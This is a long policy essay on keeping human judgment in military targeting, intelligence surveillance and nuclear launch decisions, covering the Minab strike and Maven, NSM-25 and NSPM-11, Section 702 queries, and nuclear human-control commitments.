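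In September a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It said the failure to verify the target "went beyond mere negligence". The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility, and President Trump said in March that he thought Iran had carried out the attack.

The evidence about AI's role is thinner. It comes mostly from unnamed officials who described an unreleased Pentagon review to Bloomberg, as relayed by Torpey. They said staff had entered the site into Maven along with other candidates, and that Maven recommended it as a target for the first day. Maven cut work on the target list from hours to minutes. Some users expected it to flag out-of-date records or contradictions, though it isn't clear why. Palantir said that it was not responsible for the underlying data or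 for finding flaws in the intelligence, and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

Just Security mentions a different report, according to which commanders bypassed warnings about outdated intelligence before the strike. The two accounts point to different failures. If users took the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound, they relied too much on the machine, but if commanders were told the record was old and went ahead, the decisive error was theirs. Both accounts could be true, at different stages of the process.

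It is also uncertain whether the strike would have happened without AI. An analyst noticed changes at the site as early as 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database. Planners working by hand from that database could have made the same mistake. In 1999 an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, and the United States blamed out-of-date databases and a faulty method of locating the target. With more time, somebody at Central Command might have looked at a recent picture of Minab, but that was not guaranteed.

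The public evidence therefore points more strongly to bad data and poor verification than to people trusting Maven too much. There is no public evidence that Maven malfunctioned.

More than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon in March what part AI had played in the Iran school strike, and it has not answered publicly. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, citing CNN, reported that investigators had interviewed service members involved in the strike but that the results were still unreleased. Officials told Bloomberg that the full report had been almost complete for months.

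Congress held a hearing on 16 September, two days before Bloomberg published its account. Witnesses warned that human approval may not be enough to keep control of AI-enabled decisions, because the software leaves people less time to intervene (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). They were concerned about software that recommends targets as well as weapons that select their own.

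### Agents that decide what to look at

The software in the missile-store example applies a fixed procedure to every building. A language-model agent can also choose what to investigate. It combines a language model with memory, access to other tools and a program that lets it plan and act in several steps. If an officer told it to "find what is supplying the missile brigade", the agent might choose which streets a drone should film, decide that one informant is more reliable than another, and stop searching when it judged that it had enough information.

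Davidovic, a philosopher at the Peace Research Institute Oslo, argues in *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?* (2026) that AI agents make the final human approval largely empty. The argument starts from four features of these agents: they take the initiative, for example by redirecting a sensor without asking; they interpret messy and conflicting evidence; they break a general goal into smaller ones; and they use what they remember to weigh new information. Armed forces want agents because of these features, but each one moves a judgment from a person to the machine.

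Davidovic compares the agent to a police officer who gives a prosecutor all the evidence of guilt but leaves out a video that supports the suspect's alibi. The prosecutor charges the suspect in good faith, but Davidovic argues that the officer determined the outcome by selecting the evidence.

Human staff have always filtered information for commanders, and a general who approves a strike has not watched the drone video. But the general can ask an intelligence officer why a report is missing, and can discipline one who hid it. Bryan Clark, a defence analyst at the Hudson Institute, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that conventional planning also involves many people with different expertise, who check one another. A single AI agent could replace many of those people and remove much of their disagreement.

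Davidovic also argues that human judgment at other points is not enough. Engineers exercise judgment when they design and test an agent, but its behaviour in battle depends heavily on the information it has taken in and stored since, so their intentions explain too little of the outcome. A supervisor cannot follow thousands of data streams in real time without help from another AI system, which raises the same problem.

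The argument is conceptual, and Davidovic offers no field data on how often agents leave out something that would have changed a decision. It also doesn't establish its boldest claim, that using agents to combine intelligence makes the required human judgment unachievable. An army could require an agent to present the best evidence against striking each target, or give analysts who haven't seen the agent's conclusions the raw data for a random sample of targets. These checks would be slow and would catch only some omissions, but they would give a person something independent to judge. Davidovic's own proposals include comparing several models and adding parts that don't depend on a language model. Davidovic thinks a ban follows logically from the argument but is unrealistic because companies are already building and selling these systems.

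The US Defense Department's AI strategy of January 2026 calls for developing AI agents for uses "from campaign planning to kill chain execution".

### Precision and records

Supporters of these tools can reply that human analysts have limited time, get tired, miss things in hours of video and forget what they read last month. Software can search every available record for a reason not to strike, and it can suggest a smaller bomb or a time when a building is empty. It can also log which records it used and who approved the result, which would help investigators after a mistake.

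The Minab strike partly supports this reply. A system that linked the analyst's 2019 remarks to the targeting database could have shown planners that the site had changed. Torpey quotes a person familiar with the work as saying that, since the strike, Palantir has added features that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies people may have missed. The features have reportedly caught some anomalies already. This is encouraging, but it also confirms that users who had expected such warnings were relying on checks the software did not yet perform adequately.

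Whether the tools save civilians depends on how armed forces use the time they gain. If software cuts the time needed to prepare a target from two hours to ten minutes, a commander can use the 110 minutes saved to verify that target or to prepare eleven more. The Pentagon was cutting its capacity to verify targets when the war began. Its civilian-harm teams had lost about 90 percent of their staff and had fewer than 20 people left, none of whom reviewed the Minab site before the launch.

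Some officers doubt that careful methods would work in a larger war. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?*, David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, suggests that a targeting system built for counter-insurgency is unlikely to be much use against an opponent like China. If so, automated checks may be the only kind that could keep up, which is a reason to build them well before they are needed.

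### Treating the kill chain as a weapon

CSIS proposes that Directive 3000.09 should cover the software that directs a drone as well as the drone itself. It bases this on the directive's own definition, which depends on what a system does. Software that combines sensor feeds, assigns targets and determines when to strike is selecting the targets, and the drone only carries out the attack. CSIS would therefore apply the term autonomous weapon to "any agent" that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, whether it is inside a munition or in the software that commands one.

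CSIS points to Ukraine, where drones fly about 80 percent of strike missions on both sides and a program called Delta connects Ukrainian drones, sensors and units. It expects such software to eventually run the whole kill chain, and it wants the United States to build its own version quickly and start experimenting with autonomy in exercises. It also notes that NSPM-11, the presidential memorandum that ordered the directive's rewrite, requires AI systems themselves to be controllable, not just the munitions they direct.

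The proposed definition would miss the cases that have caused the most concern. Maven recommends targets but doesn't engage them, so as long as people approve the strikes, it isn't an autonomous weapon under the CSIS wording. At most it would be semi-autonomous, and so exempt from senior review. CSIS also says the directive would cover any agent "whose actions can lead to a kill". This would include Maven, but it might also include a program that schedules refuelling aircraft or translates intercepted calls.

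Weapon reviews may also be the wrong tool. Before Minab, a realistic test might have shown that Maven did not warn about old records, but it would not have corrected the database or replaced the missing staff. Bill Bender, a retired Air Force general, supports congressional oversight of planning software but told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the challenge would be loosening restrictions in time as the technology improved. Just Security's article on the Pentagon's definitions also recommends an update rather than an overhaul.

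CSIS is right that once software can rank targets and send orders to drones, removing the human approval may take only a small change to the code. These objections don't affect that point. It would be better to test the ranking before anyone makes that change.

Other proposals cover this software whether or not it can fire a weapon. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues, 2025) proposes extra oversight for any system that needs machine learning to work and contributes to decisions or advice on lethal force, even under human supervision. It lists Maven and Lavender among the deployed systems that qualify. This definition would not cover a program without machine learning that ranked targets by fixed rules from an outdated database.

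The House version of the 2027 defence bill would extend the directive to AI "intended to support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force. The Senate version would require commanders or operators who use AI for targeting to understand the context and be able to intervene. Just Security points out that the Senate proposals behind these clauses do not specify how much time and information a reviewer needs, or what to do when hundreds of recommendations arrive at once.

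## Human review in intelligence and surveillance

US intelligence agencies describe human judgment in much the same words as the rules on weapons do, but they have seldom promised that a person will approve each action their software takes. Human review protects people when an officer checks a target before a strike, but in surveillance the review itself intrudes on privacy, because an analyst who checks an intercepted message has to read somebody's private correspondence.

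### From the weapon to the analyst

Military officers already counted analysts among the people in the loop when they argued about drones. DiNapoli quotes Brian Burridge, a British air marshal, who wrote in the 2000s that armed forces could not remove "the commander, the analyst, those who wrestle with ambiguity". Burridge was writing about attacks, but intelligence agencies later used the same language for work that may never lead to one.

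In July 2020 the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the US intelligence agencies, published six principles for the ethical use of AI. FedScoop reported that the office had made them consistent with the Defense Department's own AI principles. The site quoted Ben Huebner, the office's head of civil liberties, as saying that the duty to ensure "an appropriate role for human judgment" also applied to intelligence. The word "appropriate" gives agencies the same flexibility that Directive 3000.09 gives commanders.

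The U.S. Intelligence Community's *Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics for the Intelligence Community* commits its agencies to temper "technological guidance with the application of human judgment", especially when an action could deprive people of constitutional rights. A companion guide, the *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community* (2020), has staff ask at what points, "if any", the decision requires a human. If an action could deprive people of their rights, staff must also ask how they will ensure that an individual is involved and accountable. A program that sorts satellite photographs by cloud cover might therefore need no reviewer, while one that helps decide who may board an aircraft would. But the guide consists of questions and is explicitly not a checklist.

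Lakshmi Raman, the CIA's director of AI, told a conference in 2025 that "we understand when it's important to have a human in the loop", according to Vanderbilt University's *AI is a strategic necessity in modern intelligence work, national security* (2025). A longer version of the quotation in The Washington Times (2025) adds "human-machine teaming", which is close to the centaur model. By saying "when", Raman promised that the CIA would choose the right occasions for human involvement, not that it would always involve humans.

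A year later the agency's deputy director, Michael Ellis, described plans to give analysts AI "coworkers". According to Defense One's *CIA employees will get AI 'coworkers'* (2026), Ellis said the software would help draft key judgments, the main conclusions of an intelligence assessment, but would not do analysts' thinking for them. Government Executive (2026) reported that humans would still be "looped into the process". Ellis expected officers to manage teams of AI agents within ten years. That would resemble supervision more than approval, since managers don't normally sign off on every step their teams take.

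Drafting key judgments is hard to separate from thinking. An analyst who starts from a finished draft can correct its errors but may not notice an explanation it leaves out. *The Quiet Cognitive Coup of Generative AI* (2026), an article in the CIA's journal, warns that AI-generated assessments sound authoritative, so analysts may give them too much weight and pass on an illusion of understanding to colleagues. Ellis also disclosed that the CIA had used AI to generate an intelligence report for the first time.

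### The 2024 rules

President Joe Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 (NSM-25), issued in October 2024, introduced the first detailed rules on AI across the national security agencies. Most of the detail was in a companion document, the White House's *Framework to Advance AI Governance and Risk Management in National Security* (2024). The framework prohibited nine uses of AI and presumed that seven others were "high-impact", which meant agencies could go ahead only with extra safeguards.

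Several of the prohibitions concerned surveillance. Agencies could not use AI to track people solely for exercising a constitutional right, such as joining a protest, or to infer someone's religion, ethnicity or politics from biometric data alone. With narrow exceptions, they could not use it to infer a person's emotional state. AI could not make the final decision on anyone's immigration status. The framework used the phrase "in the loop" only in its nuclear prohibition.

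The high-impact uses included identifying people in real time from biometrics alone for military or police action, and classifying someone as a suspected terrorist in a way that could affect their liberty, job or right to enter the country. Before using AI in these ways, an agency had to assess the risks, test the system in realistic conditions and train its operators. It also had to guard against overreliance on the software and name the people accountable for decisions. Human involvement meant "appropriate human consideration and/or oversight", which could mean either approving each decision or supervising the system generally.

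Under the framework's rules for written intelligence, an agency could publish a report based solely on AI output if it gave readers sufficient warning. Using AI as the only means of producing finished analysis also counted as high-impact, which required extra safeguards. So if software had written the CIA's first AI-generated report by itself, the framework would have called for a warning and those safeguards, but no particular amount of human work on the text.

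Agencies could also waive the framework's safeguards, but not its prohibitions. According to AGORA's archived copy of the framework, *National Security Memorandum on AI* (2024), an agency's chief AI officer could waive a safeguard for up to a year at a time if the safeguard would increase risks to privacy or safety, create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations or do exceptionally grave damage to national security. The officer had to inform the White House within three days, and the Defense Department and the intelligence community had to publish the number of waivers every year.

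The framework was a presidential instruction to officials and, according to a footnote, created no rights enforceable in court. A traveller whom software had wrongly marked as a terrorist could not have sued the agency for skipping a required test.

### What NSPM-11 changed

In June 2026 the White House memorandum NSPM-11 rescinded NSM-25 "and associated guidance", which appears to include the framework. The new memorandum bars agencies from using AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and requires them to respect the Constitution and privacy law. It makes commanders and agency heads responsible for compliance. It does not list prohibited or high-impact uses, or specifically require human review.

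The practical difference is largest for uses that the law may allow. Under the 2024 framework, an official who wanted software to guess people's religion from their faces could see at once that this was prohibited. The official now has to check whether another law or rule forbids it, and a lawyer may have to argue about the answer.

NSPM-11 leaves the details to a new policy on AI in national security systems. The director of the Office of Management and Budget was to issue it with the Committee on National Security Systems, an interagency body that mainly handles cybersecurity. Like the update to Directive 3000.09, the policy was due by 3 September 2026 and had not appeared in public by early December. A classified annex to the memorandum was due at the same time, so some of the rules may be secret.

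NSPM-11 could restore much of what was lost when NSM-25 was rescinded. It calls for consistency, where appropriate, with the budget office's 2025 rules for civilian agencies, which require human oversight of high-impact AI. For now, surveillance falls under older laws and orders, including the Constitution, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, the main presidential order on intelligence. The rescission does not obviously affect the 2020 ethics principles, because they predate NSM-25 by four years, but agencies must now bring all their AI policies into line with NSPM-11.

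A further review is under way. In October, DiMolfetta (2026) wrote in *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* that a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, had 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities. Its deadline is therefore around the start of February 2027.

The government argues that the old rules slowed down people who needed better tools. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) describes NSM-25 as outdated and says it burdened the adoption of AI with "ideological mandates" and encouraged dependence on single suppliers. The fact sheet also calls civil liberties "non-negotiable". It gives no example of an operation that the framework delayed or prevented, so the claim about burdens is hard to judge. But the framework required assessments, tests, inventories and training across many agencies, and these take time.

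The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) campaigns for stronger limits on government AI. In *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), it accused the administration of supporting rights in words only and giving agencies little idea of how to protect them. It also objected that the memorandum refers to the privacy of "American citizens", when constitutional and privacy protections also cover many noncitizens.

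EPIC's first objection is the stronger one, at least until the new policy appears. The wording about citizens matters less legally, because a presidential memorandum cannot repeal a statute, and the same passage of NSPM-11 refers to the Constitution's protections without limiting them to citizens. The wording could still influence an official who has only the memorandum for guidance.

Two former officials, Vinh Nguyen and Horowitz, take a more favourable view of the memorandum in separate assessments in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*. Horowitz, who oversaw the 2023 weapons directive, sees more continuity than change and thinks accountable commanders are the right foundation, but doubts that people will trust this White House to apply the policy. Nguyen, the National Security Agency's first chief responsible AI officer, points out that the memorandum forbids unlawful domestic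 surveillance but does not settle who decides what is unlawful. The company Anthropic had tried to set its own limit by contract. Nguyen wants Congress to write the prohibition into law.

### When a person's attention is the intrusion

Suppose a woman emails her sister about a medical diagnosis. Software can scan the message for signs of a terrorist plot, find none and delete its copy without anyone learning about her illness. But if an analyst reads the message to check the software's result, a stranger learns about it. More human review would make a drone strike safer, but here it reduces the woman's privacy.

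Richard Posner, then a federal appeals judge, took this idea furthest in *Our Domestic Intelligence Crisis*, an article for The Washington Post in December 2005. He argued that machines cannot invade privacy merely by collecting and processing data, because "a computer is not a sentient being". He added that computer sifting protects privacy because it keeps intelligence officers from reading most private data. On this view, the intrusion begins when a person looks at what the machine has selected.

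In *Illinois v. Caballes* (2005), the US Supreme Court held that a trained dog's sniff of the outside of a lawfully stopped car is not a search, because it reveals only whether illegal drugs are present. The legal scholar Orin Kerr argued in the same year that police search computer data when they expose it to human observation, not when a machine copies or processes it.

In *Surveillance by Algorithm* (2014), the security writer Bruce Schneier replied to the comparison of software with animals. People don't mind undressing in front of a dog because the dog will not remember the details or tell anyone, but a computer can store everything and show it to a person years later. If the software keeps its copy of the woman's email, her privacy depends on the rules and the people who control that copy, and both may change.

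Software can also harm people without anyone reading their messages. It might mark the woman for extra questioning at an airport because her email mentioned radiation treatment. In *The Boundaries of Privacy Harm* (2011), the legal scholar Ryan Calo counts the unexpected or forced use of personal information against someone as a privacy harm in itself, even when no human observes it. Posner could answer that the harm is an unjustified search at the airport, not a loss of privacy. But that answer would not help the woman much, and it leaves open who should have checked the software's decision.

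Another reply is that people may change their behaviour because they think they are being watched. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that traffic to Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell after the June 2013 revelations about the National Security Agency. This is evidence that surveillance can discourage lawful reading, but it only partly answers Posner because it doesn't separate the effect of scanning from the effect of fearing that a person might look.

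Language models weaken Posner's distinction in another way. He was describing computers that searched for names, addresses and telephone numbers. A language model can summarise years of a person's correspondence and tell an officer whether that person is ill, in debt or having an affair. The officer would learn this without opening any messages. If privacy depends on what other people find out about someone, reading the summary can be as intrusive as reading the emails.

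Posner's argument is therefore most convincing for software that immediately discards nearly all the data and does nothing else with it. It is much weaker for software that keeps the data, acts on it or explains it to people.

### How US rules treat the moment of looking

For many years the Defense Department's rules contained a version of Posner's distinction. Under its 1982 regulation, an agency had "collected" information about an American only when an employee received it for use in official duties. Electronic data counted only once the agency had processed it into intelligible form, so an agency could store an unprocessed recording without having "collected" it. A 2016 manual changed the definition so that collection happens when the agency receives the information, whether or not anyone has looked at it.

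Human review still matters under Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which Congress added in 2008. Section 702 allows the government to collect the communications of foreigners abroad and to compel American companies to help. A special court approves the general procedures, usually once a year, but does not approve individual targets. There were about 292,000 targets in 2024. If a target emails a man in Ohio, the government may collect the whole exchange without a warrant, although it could not have targeted the man himself.

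Some of this collection begins with equipment on the internet's main cables, which scans passing traffic for targets' email addresses and other identifiers and keeps what matches. Many people's messages are scanned without anyone at the agency reading them. Opponents regard the scanning itself as a search, while defenders stress how little of the traffic the government keeps.

The next step is the query, when an official searches the stored messages. An FBI agent might type in the name of the man in Ohio. Under rules Congress set in April 2024, the agent generally needs a written justification and advance approval from a supervisor or lawyer, and the Justice Department audits the query afterwards. With limited exceptions, the agent may not search solely for evidence of an ordinary crime.

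A supervisor who decides whether an agent may read a man's messages is a human in the loop, but one who controls another person rather than a machine. Unlike an analyst who checks a machine's alerts, the supervisor can often decide without reading the messages, because the question is whether the agent has a good enough reason to read them.

The extra approval was added because agents had misused their access. Software made it as easy for them to search for thousands of people as for one. In an opinion released in 2023, the surveillance court described one FBI search that covered 19,000 donors to a congressional campaign. The person who ran it said the campaign was a target of foreign influence, but Justice Department reviewers found that only eight of the search terms had sufficient ties to foreign influence activities.

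Many civil-liberties groups want a judge rather than a supervisor to approve searches for Americans in Section 702 data. The FBI has argued that the government already holds the messages lawfully and that applying for warrants would be too slow. In April 2024, a proposal to require a warrant failed in the House of Representatives on a 212–212 vote. Congress then extended Section 702 for only two years, so it had to take up the question again in 2026.

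Courts have also started to treat searching stored messages as a separate step from collecting them. In *United States v. Hasbajrami*, an appeals court ruled in 2019 that such searches could raise their own constitutional questions even if the collection had been lawful. In a decision made public in January 2025, a federal trial judge in New York held that the FBI had needed a warrant for its searches in that case, but allowed the evidence because the agents had acted in good faith. The trial court's decision does not bind other courts, but it contradicts the idea that lawful collection makes all later searches lawful.

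Some privacy protections work only if somebody reads the message. The National Security Agency's rules have required analysts to destroy certain communications of Americans once they recognise them as such. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, reported in 2014 that this rarely led to deletion. An unread message from the man in Ohio may therefore stay in the database until the general time limit expires.

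AI agents will make it harder to decide what counts as a query. The statute defines a query as the use of search terms to retrieve communications. An agent that works through a whole collection and reports anything unusual might use thousands of terms that no official typed or saw. The agent will be useless if a supervisor has to approve each term, but a supervisor who approves them all at once will be authorising a search without knowing whom it concerns.

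### Ten million messages

It is hard to combine accuracy with privacy. Suppose software scans ten million messages in a day, and 100 of them reveal real threats. If the software catches all 100 but also flags 0.1 percent of the harmless messages, it raises about 10,000 false alarms, and only about 1 percent of its 10,100 flags are real. For half the flags to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to be 0.001 percent, a hundred times lower.

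An analyst needs five minutes to read each flagged message and its context. Reading them all takes about 842 hours, a full day's work for about 105 analysts. The agency can require an analyst to approve each flag before anything happens, or it can let the software put every flagged sender under closer monitoring while analysts check a random 5 percent of the flags and stop the program if it performs badly.

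| | Approve every flag | Check a 5 percent sample |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst time per day | 842 hours | 42 hours |
| Harmless messages that an analyst reads | About 10,000 | About 500 |
| Harmless senders monitored without any human check | None | About 9,500 |
| If the analysts stay at home | The software monitors nobody new | The software monitors every flagged sender |

Requiring analysts to approve each flag protects innocent people from the software's mistakes, but the analysts have to read those people's messages to do it. With sampling, analysts don't read most of these messages, and mistakes among the unread flags go uncorrected. The sample would quickly show that about 99 percent of the flags were wrong, which is useful for deciding whether to run the program at all. Analysts still would not know which of the 9,595 unread flags were wrong.

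Analysts make errors too. If they wrongly confirm 2 percent of the false alarms, they will approve the monitoring of 200 innocent people along with the 100 real threats. Two-thirds of the people being monitored would be innocent, even though a person had approved every case. Analysts with quotas might wrongly confirm even more false alarms.

Neither arrangement detects threats that the software misses. If it caught only 90 of the 100, the other ten would be among nearly ten million unflagged messages. Analysts would have to read about a million of these at random to find one threat, which would take some 83,000 hours and invade many people's privacy. A far better test is to plant artificial threats in the traffic and count how many the software catches, although planted messages may be easier to recognise than real ones.

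The best arrangement depends on what a flag leads to. If the software merely keeps a message for another week, checking a sample may be enough. If it puts someone on a watch list, the case for individual approval is much stronger. The intelligence community's 2020 guide makes roughly this distinction. The agency could also run a second, independent program on the flags. If that program removed 95 percent of the false alarms and kept 95 of the 100 threats, analysts could read the remaining 595 messages in about 50 hours, but no person would see the other five threats.

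The example also shows a limit to the comparison with a police dog. The Supreme Court assumed that the dog reveals only contraband. When 99 of every 100 alerts lead an analyst to a harmless message, the scan also exposes messages that people have a right to keep private.

### What a reviewer adds

In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the law-review article that listed nine roles for people in automated decisions, Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price argue that adding a person creates a new system of human and machine, with faults that neither has alone. By their argument, engineers should not treat the analyst in this example as a filter added to the software.

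They call the usual mistake the "MABA-MABA trap", after an old engineering practice of listing what "men are better at" and what "machines are better at". A policymaker sees that software is bad at understanding context and that people are good at it, and so requires a person to review the output. DiNapoli quotes their blunter name for this, the "slap a human in it" approach. It fails if the conditions of the job prevent the person from using the ability they were brought in for. For example, an analyst may understand sarcasm but see only one sentence from a long joke between friends.

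Crootof, Kaminski and Price warn that a system combining a human and a machine can have the weaknesses of both. The human can slow the machine down, human prejudice can make consistent software inconsistent, and the machine's pace can leave the human no time to consider context. The intelligence community's guide covers part of this problem by instructing staff to ask how adding an accountable person may itself produce bias.

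They want regulators to decide what a reviewer is for and then regulate the whole system, including its staffing, training and screens. They do not conclude that agencies should remove people. In surveillance, a reviewer who is there to correct errors needs the full conversation and enough time, while one who is there to protect privacy may need to see as little as possible, perhaps with the names hidden, and must be free to close the file. A reviewer who has to give reasons to somebody the agency has put on a watch list needs software that shows how it reached its score.

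These purposes can conflict, so a rule that only requires human review leaves the hardest choice to whoever designs the screen. The argument rests on legal case studies and earlier research on how people work with machines, not on tests of intelligence software. It is a good reason to test an agency's analysts and software together, but it cannot be used to predict how often a particular pair will fail.

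### Secrecy around an opaque system

Outsiders would have trouble finding out whether human review was working well. Ashley Deeks, a law professor and former White House lawyer, describes this problem in *The Double Black Box* (2025). The first box is the AI, whose reasoning even its users may be unable to follow, and the second is the government secrecy that hides the system from nearly everyone else.

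In civilian life, people outside an organisation can partly make up for opaque software. If a bank's program rejects too many applicants from one district, the applicants can compare notes, journalists can test the program and a court can order the bank to produce its records. Someone monitored by an intelligence agency usually doesn't know it. When the Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, sued over the National Security Agency's scanning of internet traffic, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal in 2021, ruling that the case could not go ahead without exposing state secrets.

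Secrecy therefore leaves more of the oversight to reviewers inside the government, and opaque AI makes their job harder. An inspector with the highest security clearance can open the agency's files but may still be unable to find out why the software flagged a particular person. The analyst who approved the flag may know only that the software gave that person a high score.

Agencies have reasons for keeping their programs secret and for using programs that people can't understand. A terrorist who knew what a scanner looked for would avoid it, and a less accurate program that people can understand might miss an attack. Deeks accepts that much of this work must remain secret and looks for substitutes for public scrutiny, including oversight by Congress, government lawyers, technology companies and allied countries.

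The 2024 framework had created some substitutes by requiring agencies to set up AI governance boards, list their high-impact uses every year and report on their oversight in unclassified form as far as possible. An article in Just Security about NSM-25 suggested that the boards might make officials justify their decisions to one another, but urged Congress to examine how the executive branch was applying the rules. NSPM-11 does not mention the boards. It calls for "reporting requirements" in the policy that was due in September, but does not specify who should receive the reports.

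Outside checks have also weakened. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board lost its quorum in January 2025, when President Trump removed three of its members. An agency could still publish figures that don't reveal whom it watches, such as how many flags its software raises, how many of those its analysts reject and how often a later audit finds that the analysts were wrong.

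## Nuclear launch and early warning

The clearest written promise to keep a human in the loop concerns nuclear weapons. Directive 3000.09 does not use the phrase "human in the loop", and the rules on surveillance mostly let agencies decide when they need a person. DiNapoli reports that in February 2024 the Pentagon's chief AI officer, Craig Martell, said he no longer thought a human could be in the loop for every autonomous decision. Eight months later, the White House forbade agencies to use AI to remove the human from decisions on using nuclear weapons.

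A promise to require human approval is easier to make for nuclear launch than for other decisions. A mistaken launch could kill millions of people, and nobody can recall a ballistic missile. The decision belongs to one person, the president, and comes up so rarely that requiring approval does not create a backlog.

Waiting for a person to decide is also less dangerous with nuclear weapons than with a ship's gun. According to the Department of Defense's *2022 Nuclear Posture Review* (2022), a public statement of nuclear strategy, the United States can launch during an attack but does not rely on doing so, because its forces are "postured to withstand an initial attack". The department expected "time for full deliberation" in the most plausible scenarios. But a missile from Russia would arrive in about half an hour, and one from a nearby submarine much sooner, so in the worst case a president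 would have only minutes to decide.

### Warning, decision and execution

People can have three jobs between the first sign of an attack and a nuclear launch. Officers judge whether the attack is real, using satellites that detect the heat of rocket exhaust and radars that search for the missiles as they rise. The president then hears their assessment and decides what to do. If the president orders a launch, crews check that the order is authentic and carry it out.

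If an early warning is wrong, the president and the launch crews can do their jobs properly and still start a war by mistake. The president can weigh the options but has no time to study raw radar data. A launch crew can confirm that an order came from the president, but not that an attack is happening.

### What each commitment covers

The 2022 review promised to keep a person "in the loop" for every step that is "critical to informing and executing" a president's decision to start or end nuclear use. This covers the officers who inform the decision by judging the warning and the launch crews who execute it. The promise applies to any kind of automation, not just AI. But it is a policy statement that no court would enforce and a later administration can replace.

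The White House framework of October 2024 used nearly the same words in a prohibition that agencies could not waive. Breaking Defense (2024) described this as one of the framework's few blanket bans and a reaffirmation of longstanding policy. The ban was narrower than the review's promise because it covered only AI used "with the intent or purpose" of removing the human. An agency could have argued that the ban did not apply to software installed to speed up warnings, even if the software left the officer with nothing to do.

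In Lima on 16 November 2024, President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China affirmed the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024). Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement (*On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan*, 2024). The Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported that China's official summary included the same point. The statement is political, not a treaty, and sets up no inspections. It mentions the decision to use nuclear weapons but not the warning before it or the launch after it.

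Congress put a related principle into law the following month in *FY2025 NDAA, Section 1638*, part of the annual defence act. The section makes it US policy that AI "should not compromise the integrity of nuclear safeguards". One safeguard is the principle of "requiring positive human actions in execution of decisions by the President" on nuclear use. A person must therefore act before a launch goes ahead, and the absence of an objection is not enough. But the section has no penalties, and its wording, "should", is weaker than "shall".

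Encode, an advocacy group that helped develop the section, presents it in *U.S. Sets Historic AI Policy for Nuclear Weapons in FY2025 NDAA* as allowing AI in early warning while keeping the final authorisation human. The section's text is less definite on both points. It supports AI that could strengthen the "security" of early-warning networks, which might mean protecting them from hackers rather than letting software judge an attack, though it doesn't forbid that either. It assumes that the president decides but doesn't bar the use of AI to make that decision.

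### What survives NSPM-11

The framework's ban appears to have ended when NSPM-11 replaced NSM-25, because officials had written the framework to carry out part of NSM-25. NSPM-11 does not mention nuclear weapons. It defines the chain of command as a "succession of individuals", which suggests that orders must pass through people. It contains no rule about who judges a warning, although its classified annex may contain one.

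Section 1638 remains in force because it is a statute. NSPM-11 did not rescind the 2022 review or the statement with Xi either, but the current government can choose whether to honour them. Older safety rules, such as the requirement that two people act together to launch a missile, do not depend on NSM-25. The end of the framework therefore doesn't authorise a machine to launch anything, but it removes agencies' clearest order to protect human judgment in assessing the warning as well as in deciding whether to launch.

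Congress may add a stricter rule. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate committee's draft of the 2027 defence act would prohibit using AI for any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon". Members of both parties had sought such a ban in 2023. The draft left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposal to ban AI from nuclear targeting, so software could still help prepare the options that a president chooses from. The House version was less detailed and deferred more to the Pentagon. The leaders of the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released a negotiated text on 8 December 2026, and the nuclear ban will become law only if it is in the version that Congress passes and the president signs.

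| | Human judges the warning | Human makes the decision | Human carries out the order | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 review | Yes, where critical | Assumes the president does | Yes, where critical | Not rescinded by NSPM-11, but replaceable |
| 2024 framework | Yes, where critical | Assumes the president does | Yes, where critical | Apparently rescinded |
| Biden–Xi statement | Not covered | Yes | Not covered | Political commitment |
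| Section 1638 | Not covered | Assumes the president does | Yes | Law, without penalties |
| Senate draft for 2027 | Not covered | Yes | Unclear | Proposed |

### A human decision on a machine's warning

Suppose software combines all the satellite and radar data and sends the result straight to the president, without any officer looking at the data. The screen shows five incoming missiles, with 98 percent confidence and 11 minutes to impact. Relying entirely on this unchecked report, the president decides to retaliate, and the crews launch. This would satisfy the Biden–Xi statement and probably Section 1638, but it would break the promise in the 2022 review.

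The confidence score would also be easy to misread. Suppose the software never misses an attack but raises a false alarm on one day in 1,000. If a real attack comes on one day in a million, there will be about 1,000 false alarms for every real one. During a severe crisis, when the chance of attack might be one in 1,000 each day, about half the alarms would be real. Operators should therefore interpret the same score differently depending on how likely an attack was before the alarm. A second sensor would help greatly if its errors were unrelated to the first one's, but much of that benefit would be lost if one faulty program processed the data from both.

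AI could still improve early warning. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* suggests that AI could process large amounts of satellite and radar data quickly, giving leaders more time. But AI that helped one country find another's nuclear forces could make the second country doubt that it could retaliate, and so set off an arms race.

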